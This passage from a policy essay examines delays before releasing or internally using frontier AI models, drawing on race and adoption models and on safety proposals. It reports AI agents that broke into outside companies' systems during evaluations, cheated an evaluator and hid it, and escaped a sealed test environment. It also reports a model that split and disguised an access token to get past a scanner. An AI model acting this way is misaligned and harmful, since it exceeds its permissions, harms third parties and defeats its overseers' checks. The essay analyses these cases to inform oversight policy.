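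Finally, a delay before release might be a first step towards slowing internal use or development. The author finds this quite possible and asks people who support delay for that reason to acknowledge it, at least to themselves. A company that has already built a review process and accepted a late launch may find it easier to apply the same process to internal use. Or it might decide that the public delay is enough and not slow its research.

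These concessions matter for Mythos, the model that prompted the essay. The author would have released it soon after training, because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. But Anthropic withheld it so that defenders could repair software first. Criminals can use unrepaired flaws to do a great deal of damage that falls short of a global catastrophe. Anyone who opposes the delay has to believe that a better-informed society later is worth more break-ins now, and the essay estimates neither the benefit nor the harm.

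### Earlier warnings about internal systems

The groups that raised the problem in 2025 wanted better protection inside companies. In January of that year, METR wrote that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still in the laboratory, as a dangerous pathogen can. Someone might steal it, employees might misuse it, or the model might sabotage research in pursuit of goals nobody gave it. METR also objected that developers who work in secret expose people to these risks without their knowledge or consent.

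METR asked companies to test models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to forecast what their next models would be able to do. It also asked them to secure a model's weights before building a more powerful one, monitor how staff and AI agents used their models, publish how they decide to go ahead, and protect whistleblowers. METR still thought tests before release were probably necessary, because they can stop customers from using a model for cybercrime or weapons.

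Apollo Research reached a similar view three months later in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). It expected AI companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and saw reasons for them to cut back outside access. It warned of losing control of a system that does AI research, and of companies gaining power that nobody outside could see. Apollo recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal systems, limit who may use those systems and for what, and share information with selected outsiders such as governments.

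*Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a report by Acharya and Delaney published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), put more weight on spies. It argued that companies' security was probably too weak to keep out a determined state. It also described how a model itself might cause harm, such as by running unauthorised copies of itself on company servers or corrupting the development of its successor. Its proposed remedies included security practices from nuclear and biological research, more government evaluations of internal systems, and help for companies from American intelligence agencies.

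### The OpenAI incident of 2026

When these groups wrote, harm to outsiders from an unreleased system was largely a prediction. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published that September, adds that the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and that no human directed the individual steps. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also reached a Modal Labs customer's systems and an account on another service.

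OpenAI had another chance to intervene on 27 June, after engineers noticed the unauthorised traffic in May and before the July audit explained it. A monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

Other developers had missed similar events. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its evaluation transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

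The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 independent experts. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents. It thought the immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its likelihood, but it refused to treat this uncertainty as reassuring. It reviewed practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power without recommending any.

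The incident is strong evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its release. It does not test the claim that a model passes its goals on to its successor. *Beware delaying public deployment* raises the concern that making developers liable for harm would delay releases but leave internal use untouched, on the grounds that internal use does no direct harm. The incident weakens this point, because the victims of the break-ins might well have had a legal claim.

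The agents were still in training and evaluation, so a check before release would have come too late, and so would a check between testing and staff use. Testing is one of the main uses supporters propose for an interval before release, but in this case the tests caused the harm. A longer interval would therefore need secure test environments, and staff who could recognise a warning and stop the work.

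### Moving the check before internal use

One reply is to keep the interval but start it earlier, so that the developer must review a model before staff can use it widely. This preserves most of the time to reflect, because nobody would be building on the model during the review and the company could still decide not to use it at all.

Companies would have a strong reason to keep the review short, since they could not use their best research tool during it. Anthropic's internal review of Mythos took 24 hours. A day may be enough to test for alarming behaviour, but it leaves little time to ask outsiders whether the model should help build the next one, and outsiders cannot contribute if they do not know the model exists.

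A government that required such a review would need to define which capabilities are dangerous, keep that definition current and catch companies that ignored the requirement. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?*, a 2026 essay, doubts that the American government has the technical capacity to check compliance with any rule on internal use.

Delaying a model's use also means learning less about it, because use can reveal problems that tests miss. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives this some weight but favors using a new model for lower-stakes work before AI research. A company could let staff use the model for office tasks first, under monitoring, while it decided whether to use it for AI research.

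CFG would move the check even earlier, before development. Governments would define which systems are too risky to build and require guarantees of safety before training began. People could then deliberate before there was a model to steal or misuse. But they would have to rely on forecasts, so they might forbid a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

### Releasing a model before using it for research

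*Beware delaying public deployment* proposes in a footnote that if a model can fully or almost fully automate AI research, the company should release it to the public before using it in its own research. Outsiders would then see what the model could do before it helped build a successor.

This proposal gives up time to reflect on the release but could provide time to reflect on the next model. But the essay sets no minimum period between the release and the start of the company's own research. If that research began the day after the release, nobody would have had time to learn anything. A three-month wait might be useful, but rivals could use the released model for their own research during that time, while its developer could not. The proposal also fits badly with models like Mythos, where the main worry is what the public might do with them.

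*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?* suggests a narrower kind of access. Once a company uses a model internally, it would have to offer the same model to researchers at rival companies. Suppose Anthropic had the best model for writing code. Google DeepMind could use it to build a better scientific model, so Anthropic would gain less from automating research and might invest less in it. Safety teams at rival companies could also look for problems the developer had missed.

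The plan keeps the outside scrutiny that an interval would provide, but it requires no wait, and several companies might start using a new model at the same moment. The essay concedes that the plan would probably speed up overall progress in the short term by bringing trailing companies back into the race. A developer could also undermine the rule by offering rivals a weakened version or charging an absurd price.

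### Telling outsiders about internal use

Reporting is less demanding for a developer than any of these changes. Maheshwari and colleagues say a company should write a risk report whenever it gives staff a substantially more capable or riskier model, and should argue in the report that the model is safe to use. They designed one format to satisfy the rules on internal use in California, New York and the European Union. The most sensitive details, such as signs that employees might misuse the model, would mainly go to regulators in confidence.

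A report creates time to reflect only if it arrives before the model starts work. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, a model could do a month of research before outsiders read about it. A late report is still useful, though. METR gives the example of a company with an unreleased model that can make photorealistic images of anything. People who know the model exists can be suspicious of the pictures they see, even if they cannot use it.

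A stricter rule could require the report several weeks before internal use begins and give a regulator the power to object. Outsiders would then know about the model while the company could still change its plans. Thieves would also learn that the company had a model worth stealing. METR acknowledges that secrecy offers some protection and compares reporting a model to reporting a software flaw, where researchers tell the people who need to act before they tell everyone else.

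## The case for releasing early and learning from use

Before release, a developer can test a model only for problems that somebody has thought to look for. Customers then use it in ways nobody planned, which exposes faults that testing missed. Supporters of early release conclude that developers learn less from a long wait than it seems. They also argue that society copes better with frequent small changes than with rare large ones, that waiting deprives people of something useful, and that defenders of computer systems need the best tools before attackers have equally good ones.

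### OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI is the main advocate of releasing early and learning from use, though it once held the opposite view. It initially withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of malicious use. At the time it expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people do, to arrive suddenly. Developers would then learn little about the dangerous model from earlier ones, and could only practise being careful. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks each will be the best guide to making the next one safe.

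OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* had already made the social part of the argument in 2023. It favoured a gradual transition because that would give people and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes were fairly low. Suppose a company improves its model every three months. If it releases each version, schools and employers adjust to four modest changes over the year, rather than facing all four at once, as they would if the company held everything back until December.

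However, if every release were delayed by the same amount, the public would get the same improvements in the same order, only later, so these steps would be no larger. They would grow if the delay led a company to skip versions or release several together.

The best evidence for learning from use comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). It describes what went wrong with the long-running model that the company withdrew from its own staff and later partly restored. In one case, the model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sealed test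 environment, got out and posted the results on GitHub.

In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when its program ran. Each step could look acceptable on its own. OpenAI's tests had missed these failures. The company then trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be minor.

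These failures are good evidence that tests miss problems. But they were discovered inside the company, and OpenAI concluded that it should begin with limited access under close monitoring. A developer could do that during an interval before public release. Even a small mistake can be hard to undo. In the contest, OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's entry, but other contestants had already seen its method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. The method was harmless, but a leaked technique for breaking into banks would have spread just as easily.

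Using one model can also improve the tests for the next. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method in which OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model to estimate how it will behave after launch. This helped the company find one kind of misbehaviour before release. OpenAI needed earlier releases to collect the conversations, which supports its approach of releasing models early and learning from their use. But if such simulations improve, OpenAI will have less left to learn from launching the next model.

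OpenAI has become more cautious about when to release models. In 2025, Sam Altman told an interviewer that the only way to deal properly with AI's risks was to "ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September 2026, the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because greater persistence had to be balanced against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). By that November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out safeguards for each stage: sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against large-scale misuse after release.

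### Who has to prove what

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objects to how the company assigns the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks OpenAI's statement of its principles favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The difference matters most when test results are unclear, because on his reading OpenAI would release the model, whereas certification would hold it back.

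The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, rejects learning from use altogether for the most dangerous systems. In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, MIRI argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, people should not build it until they know how to avoid that outcome, because they can learn from errors only if they survive them.

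OpenAI accepts some of this. It has written that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might restrict the model to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. OpenAI expects to recognise when mistakes become too serious, because it thinks progress is gradual and each model gives warning of the next. That warning may not come if abilities jump or a model hides what it can do.

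### When time itself brings knowledge

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models when slow adoption of a new technology is beneficial. In the model, every sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely.

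A sector should adopt the new technology when

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if it is coming, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the total future loss to a sector that is stuck. In their example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. The yearly risk of getting stuck is then only 0.5%, but L is so large that full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year.

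If the technology grows by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption here because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the losses of a stuck sector also grow by 3.8% a year. They discount the future at 4% a year, which makes the total loss 500 times its first year's value. With 2.6% growth, the total is about 71 times that value. The long delay therefore depends heavily on the assumption that damage keeps growing for ever. When damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, they find that faster growth should speed up adoption.

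They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They justify this simplification by arguing that people can recognise many possible misuses before adoption is widespread, but they acknowledge that people might learn more from early use and leave that case for later work.

Even if its assumptions are right, the model gives little support for a short wait before releasing a single AI model. In the example, twenty years without a disaster lower the estimated risk of one from 20% to about 8%, but three months lower it only to 19.8%. To justify a three-month wait, people would have to learn much faster than that, through testing or other deliberate work. The model better supports adopting AI gradually across the economy after release, starting where the damage would be smallest.

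### When only use brings knowledge

Joshua Gans, another economist, changed the assumption about learning and got a different answer. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he assumes that harm becomes visible only when people use AI, and that wider use makes the harm more likely to show. Gans also points out that the benefits are better documented than the harms. Many studies have found that AI makes workers more productive, especially those with less skill or experience.

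The model has two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit b in each, and if the AI is harmful, it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The chance of harm is p. Suppose first that a regulator can withdraw the AI once harm appears. Full adoption is worth b − pd in the first period. If harm appears, the regulator withdraws the AI and the second period is worth nothing. If not, which has probability 1 − p, the second period brings another b, which Gans multiplies by a weight w because later benefits count for slightly less. Adoption is worthwhile when the sum is positive:

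p < (1 + w)b / (d + wb)

(The January 2024 manuscript prints d − wb in the denominator, which does not follow from its own payoff formula.)

If the damage is three times the benefit and w is close to 1, this allows adoption when the chance of harm is below about one half. Without learning, the limit would be one third. It can therefore make sense to release something that will probably do more harm than good in the short run, because people can learn from its use whether to keep it.

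If nobody can withdraw the AI, then under the same numbers full adoption is best only when the chance of harm is below about 20%. Above that, partial adoption is best for a while, since people learn from it and it limits the lasting damage. Irreversibility therefore favors caution in both economic models, but Gans's model still gives a hesitant regulator some reason to begin.

Gans also considers "lab learning", in which tests reveal harm without anyone using the product. If a release is reversible, the tests can continue while customers use the product, and the regulator can withdraw it if the tests reveal harm. Waiting for the tests then makes sense only if the expected damage already exceeds the benefit. Many supporters of an interval assume that testing has to come first, but they need to justify that assumption for a model that its developer can switch off.

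The result depends on Gans's assumption that one period of full use reveals any harm for certain, and that the regulator can then stop it completely. Gans mainly had in mind lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. If an AI model helped someone design a biological weapon, the harm might not be apparent until after an attack, and withdrawing the model could not undo the deaths. Gans thinks laboratory tests suit products such as medicines, where results carry over to ordinary use, but work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. For example, AI might at first make school assessment harder and discourage students, but later give them a personal tutor, and a short test would catch only the early harm.

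### Limited release and speed limits

A developer can try a model on a limited number of users before giving it to everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues study a rule under which a regulator either allows release at once or requires such a trial first, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. The trial is most useful when people are very uncertain about the harm and can still reverse the release. The number of users needed depends on the harm. A trial with a few hundred might reveal that a model gives bad medical advice, but not that it polarises an election.

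They prefer this rule to a tax on expected harm because developers may be more optimistic than the rest of society, and a regulator cannot see what developers really believe. A tax that would make a worried developer run a trial might not change a confident developer's plans. They cite Anthropic's limited release of Mythos as an example of such a trial. But Anthropic said the release was for defence, and a group chosen to repair software may not use the model as ordinary customers would.

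Another design caps how quickly a technology can grow. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning from use with learning from the passage of time, and allow each to affect the other. For example, a side effect may appear only after many people have used something for a long time. The regulator sets the upper limit at the pace it would choose, given what it knows, if it were in charge of expanding the technology. A company may go more slowly, and the limit changes as evidence arrives.

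They prove that this rule gives society the best guarantee against the worst case when the regulator does not know what the company has learned or how much risk it wants to take. It is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. They assume that nobody can scale the technology back, which fits an open-weight model better than one its developer hosts. They leave open where the limit should be and who should set it. On this view, an interval before release is a limit of zero outside users, which makes sense only while people are learning enough during it to justify losing the benefits of use and the lessons from a small group of users.

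### A three-month wait in numbers

The value of testing before release depends heavily on how good the tests are, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company has finished a model that would be worth $10 million a month to its users but has a 10% chance of doing $1 billion of damage. The company can release the model now, or test it for three months and fix any problem it finds. If the tests miss a problem, the model still does the full damage.

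| $ million | Release now | Wait, with tests that reveal 80% of harms | Wait, with tests that reveal 10% of harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damage | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| Benefit lost during the wait | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total expected cost | 100 | 50 | 120 |

Compared with releasing at once, waiting saves $50 million on average if the tests are good but costs $20 million more if they are poor. The two choices break even when the tests reveal 30% of harms. If the chance of harm were 3%, waiting would not save money even with the good tests.

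The good tests may also reveal most harms early. Suppose they reveal 60% of harms in the first month, preventing $60 million of expected damage, another 15% in the second, preventing $15 million, and 5% in the third, preventing $5 million. If each month of delay costs $10 million in lost benefit, the company should release the model after two months.

If the developer could spot the harm in use and withdraw the model after only a quarter of the damage had occurred, releasing at once would cost $25 million on average. Waiting and using the good tests would cost $35 million, so releasing early would be cheaper, as in Gans's model. The original figures would still apply to an open-weight model, because the developer could not withdraw it.

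The best time for a company to release a model may not be the best time for society. Suppose the company earned the full $10 million a month but would pay for only a fifth of any damage. It would expect to lose $20 million by releasing now and $34 million by waiting, even with the good tests. It would therefore release the model at once, although waiting would be better for society as a whole. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies across an economy also adopt a risky technology too fast when other people bear part of the damage.

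The share of harms that tests reveal is the hardest of these numbers to know, because a developer cannot count the harms it has missed. It could estimate the share afterwards by listing every serious problem found in its last few models and recording which ones its tests caught before release. This record would help settle the dispute over iterative deployment, though it would omit harms nobody had noticed yet and so overstate how well the tests worked.

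### Whether delay disarms the defenders

The argument about defenders became public in June 2026, after American export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Nearly 150 people signed it, including security chiefs, researchers and company founders, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

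The signatories argued that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. The dispute concerned Fable's ability to write proofs of concept, which are code showing that someone could exploit a flaw. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) explains that an attacker can use such code as a blueprint, while a security team uses it to understand the flaw and protect its systems. Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. The signatories added that other models, including Kimi 2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could do what Fable did. Stamos believed that Chinese attackers were already using and stockpiling such flaws, and he described fixing them as a race.

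Some security experts also feared that if governments punished companies for models that can find flaws, the companies might remove the ability, and defenders would lack it even after the restrictions ended. That month, the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. According to Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI*, the company warned that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and should not become the long-term default.

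Some people who work in security criticized the letter. SC Media reported that Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, thought its claims contradicted each other and pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway. The signatories' case does have a tension, because if other models could do the same work, attackers gained little from Fable, but defenders also lost little when it disappeared. The signatories could answer that Fable was better at the rest of a defender's job, but that advantage would also help any attacker who got past its safeguards.

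The letter is also only indirect evidence about an interval before release, because it opposed the sudden withdrawal of a model that the public already had. Supporters of an interval can reply that a limited release helps defenders more than a public one, because it gives them a head start. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter on cyber defence in August 2026. In the text on OpenAI's website, the signatories ask AI companies to give access, money and training to defenders, especially those who protect critical infrastructure with few resources.

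Giving defenders a head start can make waiting worthwhile even if tests detect few harms. In the invented example, suppose defenders spent three months making repairs that reduced the damage from a harmful model from $1 billion to $600 million. If tests detected only 10% of harms, waiting would cost $84 million on average, compared with $100 million for releasing at once.

Whether a head start protects people depends partly on who gets it. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for limited access to Mythos, had about 200 members. A small hospital outside it benefits only if a member finds the flaw in the hospital's software, the software's maker repairs it and the hospital installs the repair. The useful measure is therefore the share of serious flaws that users have fixed by the time the model goes public. The delay protects people if that share rises quickly during the limited release.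 If it barely rises because software makers have more reports than they can handle, a longer delay will do little good unless they get more help.

Researchers also need to measure what attackers can already do. They could give a withheld model and the best public ones the same programs, containing flaws known only to the researchers, and compare how many each finds and can exploit. If the public models do nearly as well, withholding the new one mainly slows the defenders. If the new model finds many flaws that the others miss, defenders have a lead they can use until another developer releases a comparable model or someone steals this one.

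## Whether an interval would weaken the race between developers

Developers hurry because they benefit from finishing first. An interval before release weakens the race only if it reduces the benefit of hurrying, and some designs do this much better than others. A small game with invented numbers illustrates the differences.

### A game with two developers

Companies A and B share a market worth 100 points. If they release comparable models on the same day, each gets 50. Every month of lead moves 5 points from the later company to the earlier one. Each company can spend a month checking its model, or skip the checks and release a month sooner. Skipping the checks costs a company 1 point in expected losses, such as lawsuits and lost customers.

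| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 45, B gets 54 |
| A skips | A gets 54, B gets 45 | A gets 49, B gets 49 |

If B checks, A gets 54 points by skipping and 50 by checking. If B skips, A gets 49 by skipping and 45 by checking. Skipping is 4 points better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip, neither gains a lead, and each gets 49 points when it would have had 50 if both had checked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out any harm to outsiders, which could be far larger than the point each company loses.

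### An equal wait for everyone

Now suppose the law makes each company wait d months after training and do its checks in that time. If A finishes training at time tA and B at time tB, the gap between their releases is

(tA + d) − (tB + d) = tA − tB

Skipping the checks no longer brings a release forward, so both companies do them and get 50 points each. This is an improvement, but because both companies wait equally long, one that finishes training a month sooner still releases a month sooner and takes 5 points from its rival. If it can save that month by cutting safety work during training, with an expected loss of 1 point, the two companies face the original game again at this earlier stage. Some ways of hurrying, such as buying more chips, may do no harm, but a fixed wait protects only the work that companies do during it.

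*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a much more detailed model with the same cancellation. Three companies compete for a commercial prize during a "takeoff period", which runs from the first AI that can automate AI engineering to the first that outperforms human scientists in every field. Only differences in arrival dates affect who wins the prize, so if every company arrived a month earlier or later, no company's chances would change.

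Gan also tests a rule that improves safety but does not limit speed. At the start, each company uses 50% of its computing power for research to make models more capable and 5% for safety, and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. If a rule raises the safety share to 25%, the companies use some of the extra safety to go faster. They raise the research share to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 54%. It would fall to about 4% if the rule also set the pace of research for everyone. The starting 75% chance of catastrophe is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.

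### A standard that hasty work makes harder to meet

A release gate can reach back into training if careless work there causes delays later. Suppose that each month a company saves by hurrying leaves faults that take k extra months to find and fix during the review. Hurrying then brings the release forward by only 1 − k months. It gains the company 5(1 − k) points and still costs 1, so it stops paying when

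5(1 − k) − 1 ≤ 0, which means k ≥ 0.8

A company gains 1.5 points by hurrying if k is 0.5, but loses half a point if k is 0.9. The threshold at which hurrying stops helping is the same whether or not the rival hurries, so a gate with a k of 0.9 ends the race to cut corners without requiring the companies to trust each other.

But a k of 0.8 would be hard to reach. The review has to delay a hasty company by almost as much time as it saved, and poor tests would miss most of its model's faults. The required k also rises with the value of a lead. If a month's lead were worth 20 points, k would have to be at least 0.95. If the developer itself decides when the review is over, k may be close to zero.

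The delay also has to fall on the company that hurried. Under Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing, a failed test at A would also stop similar work at B. If both paused for the same time, A would keep its one-month lead and gain 4 points. The scheme discourages haste only if B can resume first, perhaps because its more careful work lets it reach the safety threshold sooner.

### Release dates twice a year

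A regulator could instead allow releases on only two dates a year. Companies that finished within the same six months would release on the same day, so small leads would often disappear. But a company that just missed a date would have to wait six months for the next one.

If a company is equally likely to finish at any time of year, finishing a month sooner gives it a one in six chance of getting its model into an earlier release. When that happens, the company gains six months, worth 30 points. The average gain is therefore 5 points, the same as without the rule.

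The deadline changes when companies feel the pressure. A company that expects to finish two months early can spend the spare time on extra checks without losing anything. One that expects to be three weeks late has 30 points at stake and a strong reason to skip some checks. If a company loses 1 point for each month it makes up by hurrying, even one running five months late would gain by doing so, since it would lose 5 points and win 30. The most rushed models would then reach the reviewers just before the deadline, along with everyone else's.

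### Using the model during the wait

A company can also benefit from a model it has not released. Suppose A's staff are allowed to use the new model during a three-month wait, and it makes their research 1.5 times as fast. They do 4.5 months' work in three months, which adds 1.5 months to A's lead on the next model, worth another 7.5 points.

A gets the full benefit only if B has nothing comparable during those three months. If B finishes its model a month after A, A has the advantage for only that month and gains an extra half-month of lead. Finishing training a month earlier is still worth 1.5 months of lead instead of one. Without the wait, B could have bought access to A's model on the day A finished it and used it for research, unless A blocked such use. The wait can therefore make the race to finish training more intense than it would be with no rule.

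Gan's model supports this with the opposite case, in which every company publishes its findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. If companies publish late, the discoverer has a head start until publication. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who could also use the findings.

A rule could avoid the problem by banning internal use during the wait as well, if regulators could enforce the ban.

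### What rivals know about each other

An interval can also affect the race by changing what developers know. Regulators and outside testers would learn how capable an unreleased model is, and some of that information might reach competitors. An early formal model of AI races suggests that this could be dangerous.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as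 a disaster.

The three researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. These balance when

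s = μ / (e × n)

with a maximum of 1. More teams and more enmity mean less safety. A higher μ means more, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

When every team's capability is public, the strongest team needs to worry only about the second strongest. Let Δ be the gap in capability between them. To win, the runner-up would have to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. This stops being worthwhile once the leader has cut its own safety to Δ/e, so the leader settles at that level. If e is 1 and the gap is 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster to stay in front.

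For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster when nobody knows any capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when everything is public. Teams that know nothing about their standing choose how much risk to take as if every race were average. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind.

Openness can lower the risk in this model. If e is 0.5 and μ is 1, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when all capabilities are public. The risk is still lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But each team chooses its level of safety only once and cannot react to what the others do, so information about a rival can affect only that choice.

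*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can react to each other. Each develops a technology until it decides to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. Beyond that point, a firm whose rival had stopped would find it too dangerous to continue alone, so whichever firm stops first can expect the other to follow. If firms learn of each other's decisions very slowly, the first to stop cannot count on this. Both may then continue indefinitely, which makes disaster certain.

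In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred that too, but thought it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster detection can make matters worse. Each firm would like to stop second, and with quick detection it loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. If the firms have only moderate trust that their rival will ever stop, a modest improvement in detection can eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop early, though a larger improvement restores it.

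Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), bears directly on a wait before release. In its model, firms can speed up and slow down. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and danger begins when the leading firm's progress gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms can avoid danger by "pacing", or advancing no faster than safety knowledge does. If they agree to pace but see each other's progress only when a model is deployed, L months after the work, a firm that secretly goes at full speed builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond. If g is one half and the lag is six months, the lead is worth three months of work at full speed.

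When the danger is small compared with the profits, the firms will not pace themselves, however quickly they can discover a rival's cheating. When the danger is great enough, they can sustain pacing however long the lag before discovery. Between these extremes, pacing survives only if the lag is short. A compulsory wait before release lengthens the lag and could therefore undermine an agreement to slow development. Reports on progress inside the company could prevent this. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having outside evaluators, such as METR's, work within the company so that a rival learns of cheating long before a launch reveals it.

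Information about capability is thus harmful in the 2013 model, where it lets a team work out how much safety it has to sacrifice to win, but helpful in the 2026 model, where it exposes a broken agreement while there is still time to respond. An interval would be safer if an outside body could tell each developer that its rivals were keeping to the rule, without revealing exactly how close they were in capability. That may be difficult when the rule limits progress, because evidence of compliance is then also evidence of capability.

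### When both companies would choose to wait

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out five conditions that make it easier for AI companies to cooperate on safety:

- Each company trusts the others to cooperate.
- Cooperation brings large benefits to all of them.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and its rival does not.
- A company gains little by taking advantage of a cautious rival.
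- All of them lose heavily if nobody cooperates.

The conditions come from one inequality. Let p be the probability that the rival cooperates. A company gets a if both cooperate, b if only it does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. It should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

In the invented game, a is 50, b is 45, c is 54 and d is 49. A company always scores 4 points more by skipping its checks than by doing them, whatever the value of p, so trust alone cannot stop the companies from skipping them. Somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a fine of more than 4 points or a gate that takes away the time saved.

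Repeated releases can also discourage companies from skipping the interval. A company that skips it once gains 4 points, but if its rival then skips as well, each later release brings the company 49 points instead of 50, so four such releases cancel the gain. Askell and colleagues think cooperation is generally easier when companies deal with each other many times, but they warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a one-time game. If a company expects its next model to put it permanently ahead, the threat of retaliation over later releases will hardly deter it.

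The game changes more if both companies share the danger. Suppose skipping exposes both to an expected loss of 8 points, instead of lowering the careless company's payoff by 1. The expected loss is the same whether one company skips or both do.

| | B checks | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 37, B gets 47 |
| A skips | A gets 47, B gets 37 | A gets 42, B gets 42 |

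A now prefers to check if B checks, but still prefers to skip if B skips, because the 8 points are then at risk anyway and skipping at least keeps A from falling behind. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one where both companies check and one where both skip. By the inequality above, A should check if it thinks the chance that B will check is above five in eight.

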